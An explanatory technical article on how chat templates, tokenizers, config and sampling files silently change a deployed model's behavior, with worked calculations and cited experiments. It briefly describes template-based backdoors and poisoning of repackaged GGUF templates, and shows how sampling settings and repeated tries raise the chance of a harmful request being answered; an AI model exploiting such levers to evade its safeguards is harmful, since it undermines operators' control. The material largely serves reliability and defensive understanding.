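# How files other than the weights change a deployed model's behavior

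## The files that ship with a model's weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its training data. To turn a typed message into a reply, a computer needs the weights and also a rule for cutting text into units, a plan of the network that the weights fill, a format for marking who wrote what in a conversation, a method for picking each next word, and a signal for when to stop. Developers store these in a few small files beside the weights. A *non-weight artifact* is any file or stored value, other than the learned weights, that a deployed model needs and that affects its output.

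Most of these files are short text files that anyone with write access to the model's folder can edit. An edit may change the model's answers, or its refusal rate (the share of harmful requests it declines), without changing its name or weights or producing an error message. The usual file names come from Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for running models. Hugging Face also runs the largest public site for sharing models.

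### A chat request from start to finish

Suppose a program sends a chat model two messages. The first has the role "system" and the content "Answer in one sentence." The second has the role "user" and the content "Why does ice float?" A language model cannot take in a list like this. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, all such a model ever does is continue a sequence of tokens, the numbered units into which software cuts text. So a *chat template*, a small program, first turns the list of messages into a single text. For the question about ice, the finished text runs in this order:

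| Piece of the finished text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| a marker for the beginning of the text | template |
| a marker that opens a system turn | template |
| Answer in one sentence. | caller |
| a marker that closes the turn | template |
| a marker that opens a user's turn | template |
| Why does ice float? | caller |
| a marker that closes the turn | template |
| a marker that opens an assistant's turn | template |

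The markers are *special tokens*, which a model's developers reserve for structure and keep out of ordinary text. Hugging Face warns that without the last marker, which opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Some models don't need this marker.

Formats differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers for the same roles. The French developer Mistral AI went through four versions of its own format, which it describes in *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*. Much of the difference between versions is in single spaces around the markers, and the company calls those spaces extremely important. By default, the first version attaches the system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation) to the first user message, while the later versions attach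 it to the last.

A template can also add text that the caller didn't write. In Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), a caller passes a single user message to SmolLM3-3B's template, and the result begins with a system turn.

The template is usually in tokenizer_config.json, though newer model folders often give it its own file, chat_template.jinja. It is a program written in Jinja2, a templating language with loops and conditions, and the serving engine (the software that loads a model and answers requests) runs it for every request. *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 article by NobodyWho, which makes software for running models, puts the template for Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines.

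The *tokenizer* splits text into numbered tokens and later turns tokens back into text. Its rules and vocabulary are in tokenizer.json, and tokenizer_config.json records which type of tokenizer to load. Hugging Face divides the work into stages. A normalizer cleans up the text, for example by making it lowercase, then a pre-tokenizer cuts it into rough chunks, and the main algorithm converts the chunks into numbers. For SmolLM3-3B, "Hello world" becomes 9906 and 1917, where 1917 stands for "world" and the space before it. A post-processor may then add special tokens at the start or end. The template has normally added these already, so a developer who runs the template and the tokenizer as separate steps has to switch off the second addition, or the model receives duplicates.

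The token numbers now enter the network, whose structure is described in config.json, the *model configuration*. This file gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and various constants. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete example for a small chatbot with 12 layers, 12 attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another), a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Transformers needs this file before it can load any weights, because it first builds an empty network from the configuration and then fills in the weights. Some entries, such as the width, must match the dimensions of the stored weights. Others, such as a constant of 0.00001 that prevents division by zero inside each layer, don't affect those dimensions, so loading the weights doesn't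 check them.

The network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Sampling* is picking one token based on these scores, and the *sampling defaults* are the settings that apply when the caller gives none. These defaults are usually stored in generation_config.json. The Hugging Face user minchyeom uploaded a Llama-type model with a 184-byte version of this file that turns on random sampling and sets the temperature to 0.6 and top_p to 0.9. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens. It then chooses from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability passes the top_p value.

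Serving engines and hosting companies use these values by default. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, applies the model's generation_config.json, and vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* warns that the file can override the engine's own settings. The hosting company Together AI refers customers to the same file in *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* and adds that it passes no value for a setting the file leaves out. NobodyWho notes that the file has no field for the order of the sampling steps, though that order can make a big difference to the final probabilities. Two engines could therefore take the same numbers from the file and sample differently.

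After each sampled token, the engine checks whether to stop. In Transformers, the answer ends if the newest token's number is on a list of *stop tokens*. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, from the documentation of a toolkit for preparing models, traces this check through the code. Llama 3 Instruct has three numbers on its list. If the list is missing, the model keeps writing until it hits a length limit. This step is fragile because three files each name an end token. Transformers uses the value in generation_config.json and falls back on config.json only if that file is absent. The values in tokenizer_config.json and config.json are left over from before about 2023, when generation_config.json did not exist. Someone who edits one file and forgets another can end up with a tokenizer whose end token is correct but has no effect on stopping.

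The tokenizer then decodes the numbers back into text, normally leaving out the special tokens. For the question about ice, this is the last step.

When a request offers the model tools, such as a weather-lookup function, the model calls one by writing text, and a *tool-call parser* has to find that text and convert it into a structured instruction. The format depends on the model. Qwen3 writes its calls as JSON, a common notation for structured data, while its successor Qwen3.5 uses nested tags and Gemma 4 has its own notation. No standard file in the model's folder specifies which parser to use. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the operator chooses one by name when starting the server. Unless the caller forces a call or asks for strict checking, vLLM extracts calls from freely written text, so they may be malformed. With the wrong parser, even a correct call can reach the user as plain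 text, and the lookup never happens.

### The same idea in symbols

Write $m$ for the messages, $T$ for the template and $K$ for the tokenizer. The network receives the token sequence $u = K(T(m))$. With weights $\theta$ and configuration $c$, it computes scores for the next token from $u$ and from the tokens $v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}$ that it has already produced. The sampling settings $s$ turn those scores into probabilities, the engine draws $v_t$, and the answer ends as soon as $v_t$ belongs to the set of stop tokens $E$. Put $T$, $K$, $c$, $s$, $E$ and any other stored values together as the artifacts $A$, and let $S$ be the serving code. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

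$$P(y \mid m;\ \theta, A, S).$$

The weights $\theta$ are one of four arguments, so two deployments with identical weights can behave differently if their $A$ differs. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a smaller version of this notation. They treat a distributed model as a pair, $(\theta, T)$, and study what an attacker can do by replacing only $T$.

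Not every edit to a template changes the model's behavior. Rewording a comment has no effect. Editing the lines that handle tools affects only requests that include tools, so a test without tools will not show the difference.

### Image classifiers and robot policies

Models that don't hold conversations also depend on these files. Before an image classifier's network receives a photograph, software resizes it, scales the pixel values and then standardizes each color channel by replacing each pixel value $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a stored mean and standard deviation. A Transformers folder keeps these numbers in preprocessor_config.json. The network produces a score for each class number, and a table in config.json translates the highest-scoring number into a label such as "cat". Swapping two entries in that table would leave the network's scores unchanged but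 give those two classes the wrong names.

Many image networks also rescale values internally using batch normalization. During training, each batch normalization layer keeps running averages of the mean and variance of the values that pass through it, and after training it uses these averages to rescale new values. The software saves the averages in the same file as the weights, although training does not adjust them to reduce the model's errors.

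A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. It commonly needs stored statistics for both its inputs and its outputs. Software standardizes the joint readings with the means and spreads of the training data before they enter the network. The network's output $\hat a$ is also in standardized units, so the controller uses a stored mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ to convert it into a physical movement, $a = \mu + \sigma \hat a$. If the stored mean is 0.2 radians and the stored spread is 0.1, an output of 1.5 becomes a joint angle of 0.35 radians. If the spread in the file is 0.2, the same output from the same weights becomes an angle of 0.5 radians. All these stored means, variances and spreads are called *normalization statistics*.

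### Who writes the files, and why GGUF packs them together

The developer who trains a model writes the first version of its files, and even that version can be inconsistent. When Mistral AI released its early models, most people outside the company relied on the Jinja templates that came with them. The company's own tokenization code instead converts a request directly into token numbers, without first assembling one long text. Users soon noticed inconsistencies and, as Mistral AI acknowledges, got better results from custom templates with adjusted spacing.

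Many people can change these files after release. People who fine-tune a model (train it further) often change its format, and they can easily publish the change. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older guide, shows how a developer can assign a new template and upload it for others to use. Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that the configuration files of derived models frequently lose general settings such as temperature and top_k (a cap on how many candidate tokens the software considers). The makers of serving engines also write templates. vLLM, for example, distributes altered versions of the official ones for Llama, Mistral and IBM's Granite models. An operator can specify a different template when starting the server, and vLLM also accepts one in an individual request.

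Volunteers who compress models are the largest group of repackagers. Developers typically publish full-precision weights, which need more memory than most personal computers have. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Fogel and colleagues report that people rely heavily on community members to produce the quantized files they run. Nine in ten quantized releases on Hugging Face use the GGUF format.

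GGUF is a single-file format that holds the weights, usually compressed, together with the tokenizer, the chat template and the settings. It comes from ggml, the project behind the number-crunching library inside llama.cpp, a serving engine popular on personal computers. The reasons for one file were practical. Earlier formats from the same project stored a model's constants as a bare list of values with no names attached. Nothing in the file identified the kind of network, and adding a new constant made existing files unreadable. GGUF replaced the list with named entries, and its designers wanted a file that a program could load with no outside information at all. The entries correspond roughly to the files in a Transformers folder:

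| What it governs | Transformers folder | Entry in a GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| structure of the network | config.json | llama.block_count, llama.attention.head_count (for a Llama-type model) |
| vocabulary and merging rules | tokenizer.json | tokenizer.ggml.tokens, tokenizer.ggml.merges |
| conversation format | tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja | tokenizer.chat_template |
| stop token | generation_config.json | tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id |
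| sampling defaults | generation_config.json | general.sampling.top_k, general.sampling.top_p |
| tool-call format | no standard file | none |

The correspondence is inexact in places. The stop-token entry in the specification holds one number, but generation_config.json can hold a list, so a converter has to record any further stop tokens some other way. According to the specification, engines that tokenize from the embedded vocabulary may also be less accurate than the model's original tokenizer. NobodyWho reports that converters typically drop the entry for the token that marks a model's private reasoning, so an engine cannot separate the reasoning from the answer unless its programmers write special code for that family of models.

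Sampling defaults are a late addition to GGUF files. In November 2025, taronaeo (2025), a llama.cpp contributor, proposed code to let the files carry them. The user's own settings take priority, followed by the values in the model file and then the engine's built-in defaults. This saves users from copying recommended values from a web page, but it also lets whoever packages the file influence how the model samples on other people's computers.

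Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face as of April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories, and found 3,130 distinct chat templates in them. The number of templates is hard to interpret by itself, since different model families need different templates. But a user has little information for judging whether a particular copy is faithful to the original. The format has an optional field for the name of the person who quantized the model. Hugging Face doesn't check that a repackaged template matches the original, which also makes it practical to poison a template.

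### What counts as a silent change

A *silent change* is a change in behavior that raises no error and leaves the model's name and weights the same. It can appear within one service after an edit, or as a difference between two companies that host the same model at the same time.

Many faults fall outside this subject because they cause errors. If config.json is missing, Transformers cannot build the network and loading fails. If vLLM has no chat template, every chat request returns an error. An operator notices these failures within minutes. A template that is valid but wrong produces fluent text, so it can go unnoticed for much longer.

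Fixing an obvious error can introduce a change that is easy to miss. The Transformers version of Mistral's template halts with an error unless each tool call's identifier has exactly nine digits, and vLLM generates longer ones. So vLLM supplies two substitute templates. One is the official template with the identifiers cut to their last nine digits. The other also adds a system prompt about using tools. vLLM recommends this second template because it makes the model much more reliable at handling several calls at once. An operator who picks it just to fix the error also gives the model new instructions.

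Inserted instructions of this kind count as artifacts. So does any provider's default system prompt, whether it is in the template or in the host's settings. A system prompt that the caller writes is part of the input. The program that parses tool calls is part of the serving code, but the stored setting that selects it is an artifact.

Quantization falls outside the definition because it alters the weights. So do errors in numerical code, such as a faulty multiplication routine for one kind of chip, because the artifacts are correct and the fault is in the serving code. Anyone who holds all the files can distinguish these causes from a faulty artifact, but this is much harder for a customer who sees only an *endpoint*, the network address at which a provider serves a named model. Stray turn markers or an answer that doesn't stop suggest a problem with the template or the stop tokens, but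 a general drop in accuracy could come from quantization, numerical errors or a faulty artifact. GGUF makes the cause harder to identify, because a converted model usually differs from the original in both its weights and its packaging. Simply comparing the two models can't show which difference is responsible, so someone has to hold the weights fixed and swap only the artifact.

The running statistics of batch normalization count as separate from the learned weights, although they are stored in the weights file. An engineer can recompute them from a fresh set of images without changing any learned weight, and the classifier's answers may shift as a result. This matters to anyone who uses a checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, to detect silent changes. New running statistics change the weights file's checksum even though every learned weight stays the same, and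 so does a new template in a GGUF file. In an ordinary Transformers folder, the template can change completely without affecting the weights file's checksum.

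## What a wrong setting does to the computation

Most entries in config.json and generation_config.json are numbers used in short formulas, so anyone can calculate the effect of a wrong value. The result depends on assumptions about the model, but it usually shows the direction of the error and sometimes explains why nobody notices it.

### Too few stop tokens, or one too many

According to Forgather, Transformers ends an answer only when the model produces a token whose ID is on the list of end tokens. A model that spells out its end marker in ordinary characters keeps generating.

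Suppose a model learned to end its answers with a token that is missing from the stop list. When the model produces that token, the engine finds no match and keeps generating until it reaches the length limit. If the answer should have taken 200 tokens and the limit is 4,096, the engine generates about 20 times as much text as it needs to. In a chat model's training data, a new turn mostly followed that token, so the model may well write the user's next question and answer that too. It may also get stuck in a loop. vLLM offers an optional detector for models that repeat a string of letters or emoji until they reach the maximum length.

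The default token limit depends on the serving engine. SGLang's basic interface stops after 128 tokens unless the caller sets a different number. llama.cpp's server has no limit by default, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page. A missing stop token could therefore add a few stray lines on SGLang and pages of text on llama.cpp.

The list of stop tokens can also be incomplete. After someone adds a chat format to a base model, generation should stop at either the old end-of-text token or the new end-of-turn marker. Forgather describes a list that still holds only the old token's ID as the most common bug after such an edit, and Llama 3 Instruct had a similar gap at its release. If a model ends 90% of its turns with the unlisted marker and 10% with the listed one, each turn has a one-in-ten chance of ending the answer, and the average answer contains ten turns.

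The opposite mistake is to list an ordinary word as a stop token. If every token has the same chance $p$ of being that word, the answer ends at token $n$ with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and its expected length is $1/p$. If the word makes up 1% of the text, answers average 100 tokens. A brief refusal of 20 tokens would then have an 82% chance of finishing before the word appears, but a detailed explanation of 300 tokens would have a chance of only $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

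The error is harder to spot when the listed token is a rarer word. At $p = 0.001$, only 26% of 300-token answers are cut short, so a developer who reads three or four of them may see nothing wrong. Real words also cluster, which the formula doesn't account for. If the listed token is the one for a blank line, every answer ends after its first paragraph, and the model seems terse.

SGLang ignores stop-token IDs outside the vocabulary because the model can never produce them. If someone types an extra digit that puts a correct ID outside the vocabulary, SGLang raises no error, and the effect is the same as leaving that stop token out.

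### When several files name a stop token

In Transformers, a value that the caller passes with the request overrides the one in generation_config.json. vLLM instead combines the end token that the engine supplies with all the end-token IDs in generation_config.json and any that the caller adds. If one source omits an ID, another can still supply it, but if any source lists an ordinary word's ID by mistake, nothing removes it.

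Until December 27, 2025, mlx-lm, a library for running models on Apple computers, read the stop token only from config.json. *Enhance load_config function to check for config file existence* (cubist38, 2025) changed the code to give generation_config.json priority, because many models define the stop token only there.

These rules matter when the files disagree. Imagine that someone adds a new end-of-turn marker to a model, enters it correctly in tokenizer_config.json and config.json, and forgets generation_config.json, which still holds the old number:

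| Engine | Where it looks | Does the answer stop at the new marker? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | generation_config.json | no |
| mlx-lm, before the fix | config.json | yes |
| mlx-lm, after the fix | generation_config.json first | no |
| vLLM | the engine's own end token and generation_config.json | yes, if the engine's own token is the new marker |

The mlx-lm fix was right for the models it targeted, but updating the library would be enough to break this one.

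### Temperature and the choice of the first word

Engineers call the network's scores *logits*. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, the software samples it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

This function is the *softmax*. If a harmful request has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2, then the probability of the refusal token is $1/(1+e^{-2/\tau})$. The last column below covers a user who sends the same request ten times.

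| Temperature | Chance that the reply starts as a refusal | Chance of at least one non-refusal in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 72% |
| 1.2 | 0.84 | 82% |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowers the refusal's probability by less than a tenth, but it makes the other opening about 3.5 times as likely.

A higher temperature can make a refusal more likely. If the refusal is 2 logits behind, its probability rises from 0.03 to 0.12 over the same range. If it is 6 logits ahead, the alternative has only a 0.2% chance even at a temperature of 1.0. The effect on the overall refusal rate therefore depends on how the margins are spread over real requests, which the formula doesn't show. A reply that starts like an answer can also turn into a refusal a sentence later. Only experiments on real models, which a later section covers, can measure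 the net effect.

An example with two candidates is also a simplification, because a vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more. Suppose that one token leads and 50,000 others are each 15 logits behind. The chance of sampling one of the others is 1.5% at a temperature of 1.0, 16% at 1.2, and 97% at 2.0, where the output would be gibberish. A top_k of 40 keeps only 39 of those other tokens, which reduces the chance at 2.0 to 2%.

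Filters like this can turn a small difference in probability into a certainty. With a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.9, the refusal in the two-token example has a probability of 0.97, which exceeds 0.9, so the software discards the alternative and the refusal becomes certain. At a temperature of 1.0, the refusal has a probability of 0.88, which is below 0.9, so the software keeps both tokens.

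The order of the steps also matters. By default, llama.cpp applies its filters first and the temperature last. It would compare the unscaled 0.88 with 0.9, keep both tokens, and then apply the temperature, which raises 0.88 to 0.97. With the same two numbers from the same file, one engine would always refuse and llama.cpp would refuse 97% of the time.

### Whose defaults apply

An engine can take its sampling defaults from the model's folder or use its own, and the values differ a lot. The last column continues the example of a refusal that is 2 logits ahead. The entries for the two model files are for an engine that applies the temperature first.

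| Source of the settings | Temperature | top_p | top_k | Chance of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own | 1.0 | 1.0 | off | 0.88 |
| SGLang's own | 1.0 | 1.0 | off | 0.88 |
| llama.cpp's own | 0.8 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.92 |
| file for Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6 | 0.9 | not given | 1.00 |
| file for Qwen2.5-VL | not given here | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 |

The values for Llama 3.3 70B are the ones Together AI uses for its hosted version. llama.cpp also has a min_p of 0.05, which drops any token with less than 5% of the most likely token's probability. Because this filter runs before temperature is applied, it removes every token whose logit is more than about 3 below the highest. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a default temperature of 1.0 and a default top_k of 50.

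vLLM changed its rule in 2025. Before version 0.8.0, it used its own defaults unless the user asked for the model's. vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, a sample program from that period, has to set an option to "auto" to get them, and a comment in the code explains that the built-in choice keeps the behavior of earlier versions. With 0.8.0, "auto" became the default. The release notes from vLLM list this among the breaking changes, the ones that may require users to adjust their own setup.

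An operator who served Llama 3.3 70B without custom settings would have moved from the first row of the table to the fourth by upgrading. In the example, refusal goes from 88% likely to certain, even though no file in the model's folder changes. If refusal were less likely than answering by the same margin, the upgrade would make answering certain.

A developer at vLLM (2025) traced one user's trouble with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text, to the new rule. The model's file sets top_k to 1, so only the most likely token is kept. That token has a probability of 1 at any temperature, so sampling stays effectively off however high the caller sets the temperature. The developer suggested restarting the server with an option that restores vLLM's own values.

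That option doesn't switch the file off completely. According to vLLM's documentation, it loads no generation configuration, but the code on the same page still reads the file for special tokens. An operator who uses the option to rule out generation_config.json as the cause of a stopping problem could be misled. The file can also set a maximum answer length, which vLLM applies as a limit to every request. When the file changes the defaults, vLLM logs a warning that the operator can see but customers can't.

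The Qwen2.5-VL case depends on *merging*, in which the caller's temperature replaces the file's and the file's other values stay in force. *SamplingParams class*, a page in the chip maker Furiosa's documentation for its serving engine, describes a different rule for programs that call the engine directly. If the caller passes a settings object, the engine uses it as it is and drops everything in the file. A caller who sets only the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B, to the file's recommended 0.6, would lose the file's top_p of 0.9.

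llama.cpp merges as well. In an example that taronaeo posted with the code that lets GGUF files carry sampling defaults, the file supplies a temperature of 0.6, and the engine fills in its own top_k of 40, top_p of 0.95 and min_p of 0.05. A reviewer, ORippler, objected that Transformers switches off nearly every filter that the file doesn't mention. A developer who leaves top_p out because the model works best without it gets a top_p of 0.95 in llama.cpp anyway. ORippler thought following Transformers would be more correct, but also called it a somewhat disruptive change.

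The llama.cpp rules continued to change in 2026. *Server becomes the source of truth for sampling parameter defaults* made the engine's web page take its defaults from the server. In April, *llama-server* (taronaeo, 2026) fixed a fault that kept the server from passing on model parameters, apparently including the sampling settings. SGLang, like vLLM, uses the model's file by default and has an option to turn that off.

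### Position, scaling and epsilon

The settings so far act on the network's output. Some entries in config.json change the calculation inside the network, and position encoding is the clearest example. Each attention head compares tokens by multiplying lists of $d$ numbers, one list per token. To make the comparison depend on distance, many models use *rotary position encoding*. The software groups the $d$ numbers into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates it. At position $n$, pair $i$ turns by the angle

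$$\varphi_i(n) = n\, b^{-2i/d},$$

where $b$ is a constant called the *base*. Comparing two tokens then involves only the difference between their angles, so it depends on how far apart they are.

With $d = 128$, $i = 32$ and two tokens 1,000 positions apart, the exponent is $-1/2$, so a base of 10,000 gives an angle of $1000/100 = 10$ radians and a base of 500,000 gives $1000/707 = 1.41$ radians. If the two arrows lined up before rotation, the pair's contribution to the comparison is proportional to the cosine of the angle, which is −0.84 for the first base and 0.16 for the second. If a network was trained with a base of 500,000 and someone changes it to 10,000, the pair counts strongly against a match at this distance, where it counted slightly in favor during training.

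A wrong base affects some pairs more than others. For $i = 0$, the angle equals the distance whatever the base, so nothing changes. For $i = 32$ and tokens 10 apart, the two bases give angles of 0.10 and 0.014 radians, whose cosines are almost identical. For $i = 8$ at the same distance, the angles are 3.16 and 1.94. The wrong base therefore disturbs some pairs even in a short test prompt, and it disturbs more of them in longer text. How much the answers suffer depends on which pairs the trained network relies on, which can't be determined from the formula.

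The base doesn't affect the dimensions of any stored weight, so a model with the wrong base still loads normally. llama.cpp reads the base from the model file, and Debian lists an option that lets an operator override it.

*Context-length scaling* adjusts the same angles so that a model can handle longer texts than it trained on. In the simplest method, linear scaling, the software divides every position by a factor. With a factor of 4, position 8,000 gets the angles of position 2,000. llama.cpp defaults to this method if the model doesn't specify one. If a conversion loses this factor, short texts get angles four times as large as they should be, and long texts may get angles that never occurred in training. If someone adds a factor of 4 to a model that trained without one, the angles of neighboring tokens differ by 0.25 radians instead of 1 in the fastest-turning pair, so the computation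 changes even for short prompts.

*Epsilon* is the constant in config.json that prevents division by zero when a layer rescales its values. The layer divides them by $\sqrt{v+\varepsilon}$, where $v$ is their variance. Batch normalization uses a similar constant. Changing epsilon from 0.00001 to 0.000001 alters the result by less than one part in 100,000 if $v$ is 1, but increases it by 4% if $v$ is 0.0001 and by 35% if $v$ is 0.00001. The error is therefore negligible in some networks and substantial in others, and finding out which requires running the network and recording its variances.

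### Crashes, nonsense and small shifts

A wrong setting can crash the software, produce visible nonsense, or shift the model's behavior slightly. Different wrong values for the same entry can cause all three. Ajibode and colleagues note that an inconsistent config.json often stops a model from loading. The small chatbot in their example has a width of 768 and 12 attention heads. Changing the width to 512 contradicts the stored weights, so loading fails. Changing the number of heads to 7 also causes an error, because 768 isn't divisible by 7. With 8 heads, the model loads, because the stored weights have the same dimensions for 8 heads as for 12, but the network then splits its lists of numbers in the wrong places and almost certainly writes nonsense.

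| Setting | Crash or rejection | Visible nonsense | Slight shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature | −1 | 2.0 without filters | 1.0 instead of 0.6 |
| stop list | text in place of a number | end token missing | a rare word added |
| network structure | wrong width | wrong number of heads | slightly wrong epsilon |
| rotary base | zero | probably a value far too small | perhaps a moderate error, in short texts |

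Automatic checks catch mainly the first class. vLLM rejects a negative temperature or a top_p above 1, and SGLang rejects invalid requests before running them. These checks test whether a value is possible, so temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 both pass. SGLang deliberately does not cap temperature at 2.

People catch most of the second class, since anyone who reads a few answers will notice gibberish or a reply that never ends. The third class gets past both, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose an upgrade moves the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and, as in the table above, the share of refusals from 0.88 to 0.84. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two shares. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a real change from chance, a tester needs about

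$$n = \frac{4\,[\,r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_1-r_2)^2} \approx 600$$

requests at each setting. The larger move from 0.6 to 1.0 takes about 77. A quick check with 20 prompts would produce 0.7 non-refusals on average at 0.6 and 2.4 at 1.0, and chance alone could easily account for such a gap.

Many tests also never use the setting that is wrong. Developers often run benchmarks at a temperature of 0, which makes the engine pick the most likely token every time. vLLM then resets top_p, top_k and min_p to neutral values, so a wrong default for any of these can't affect the score. A wrong length limit or repetition penalty (a setting that discourages repeated tokens) in the same file can still affect it. A test program that sends its own temperature hides a wrong default temperature, and a test with short prompts may miss a wrong rotary base.

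Comparing answers word for word before and after an update doesn't reliably show whether a setting is wrong. According to SGLang's documentation, logits can vary slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling, so even a fixed random seed (the starting number for the random choices) may not reproduce an answer. The vLLM release that changed the sampling defaults also removed the engine's default seed, so a tester who didn't set one would have expected answers to differ after that upgrade anyway.

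## Experiments on prompt format and tokenization

Researchers measure the effect of a wrong template or tokenizer by changing one of them, leaving the weights alone, and scoring the model on the same tasks before and after. In results from 2025 and 2026, splitting ordinary text in odd ways generally hurt performance far less than damaging the tokens that mark structure. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a single punctuation mark in ordinary text can have a large effect.

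### One word, several token sequences

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer cuts text into bytes and then joins neighboring pieces in a fixed order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. This is the *canonical* tokenization, but the vocabulary also allows *non-canonical* ones. For example, if an underscore stands for a space, the canonical tokenization of " cat" might be the single token [_cat], while [_][c][at] is non-canonical. Both decode to the same text, but the network receives different token IDs. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

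A deployed model could receive non-canonical tokens if, for example, a converter loses some of the joining rules. Every token would still be in the vocabulary, so nothing would raise an error.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scores of three instruction-tuned models fell on 20 benchmarks when prompts were tokenized in non-canonical ways, without any retraining (*Broken Tokens?*). They split the prompt either at random into pieces finer than the canonical tokens or into single characters. The table gives the share of its normal score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

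| Model | Random splitting | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages make the weaker results look better than they are, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, random splitting lowered OLMo-2's score from 77.0 to 39.6. Guessing alone would earn about 25, so OLMo-2 lost nearly three-quarters of its margin over chance. Qwen-2.5 lost only 1.8 points on the same test.

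Among the three models tested, those with higher normal scores also tolerated unusual token splits better. Three models are too few to show whether this holds for stronger models, and all three are small models from 2024. Splitting text into smaller pieces generally did more harm.

On some tasks, a non-canonical tokenization improved accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. When they split programs into single characters, the model chose the correct description of a program 82.9% of the time, up from 68.6%. A tokenizer change can therefore improve one skill while damaging another, and an average over many tasks may hide both effects.

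### Why chat models cope and base models don't

A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of requests and responses. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into single characters, the models produced garbled strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At most 32% of the words in their output were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

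Two small tests suggest why. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B both repeated an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time, so both could recover the word. But when they had to pick the misspelled word from a pair, where the correct word was split oddly and the misspelled one normally, the base model scored 48% and the chat model 56%, close to chance. Both versions seem to treat odd splitting as bad spelling. The base model continues in the same style, while instruction tuning has taught the chat model to write fluently however the request looks.

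To find which part of the tuning mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one feature of the procedure each time. With the ordinary chat template, 0.786 of the words in its answers were on the list. With no template, and each request simply joined to its response, the figure was 0.0698. A template made of the plain words "Question" and "Answer" preserved the tolerance, so special tokens were not essential. When the researchers kept the template but replaced the requests and responses with two halves of a single passage, the score was only 0.181, so a template alone was not enough.

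This result is about training, since each version of the model has different weights. The researchers trained one version without a template and also tested it that way, so the result doesn't show that a normally trained chat model loses its tolerance when an operator drops the template.

### A model without its tokenizer

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a failure that lost the text, which odd splitting preserves. A small classifier sorted patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by medical urgency. Its folder had no tokenizer files, yet it loaded without an error. The loading software created a vocabulary of five tokens for a network built for 250,002, and every word became the same "unknown" token. The classifier then gave the answer it defaults to when it has no information.

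The outputs looked normal, with well-formed probabilities, repeatable answers and labels in the right order. Bayizere at first concluded that the model itself had collapsed onto one class, and realized the mistake only when the results contradicted an earlier record. The project's test script now measures the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens, and stops with an error if they are wrong. The live service has a separate check that prevents it from starting if certain settings, such as the maximum input length, differ from those recorded in training. The tokenizer check would be a sensible addition there.

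The check would catch fewer errors on a modern chat model. Byte-level tokenizers, like those of Llama 3 and Qwen, can encode any text, so they produce no unknown words to count. A tokenizer with the right vocabulary size but a few wrong merge rules would also pass.

Bayizere's classifier was sensitive to small changes in the text even with its tokenizer in place. Across 200 inputs, capital letters changed the predicted urgency in 31.5% of cases, one typing error in 21.0%, missing punctuation in 5.0% and extra spaces in none. The inputs came from only nine distinct sentences, so the percentages are rough. Bayizere notes that the tokenizer treats capital and lowercase letters differently and that the model was never very confident, either of which could explain the changes.

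### Removing the template from a finished model

In at least one experiment, models were more accurate without a chat template, although removing the whole template should damage the prompt's structure most. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares accuracy with and without the template on 200 mathematics questions per model, using the same one-example prompt in both conditions. Applying the template lowered accuracy on all six models, typically by a substantial amount.

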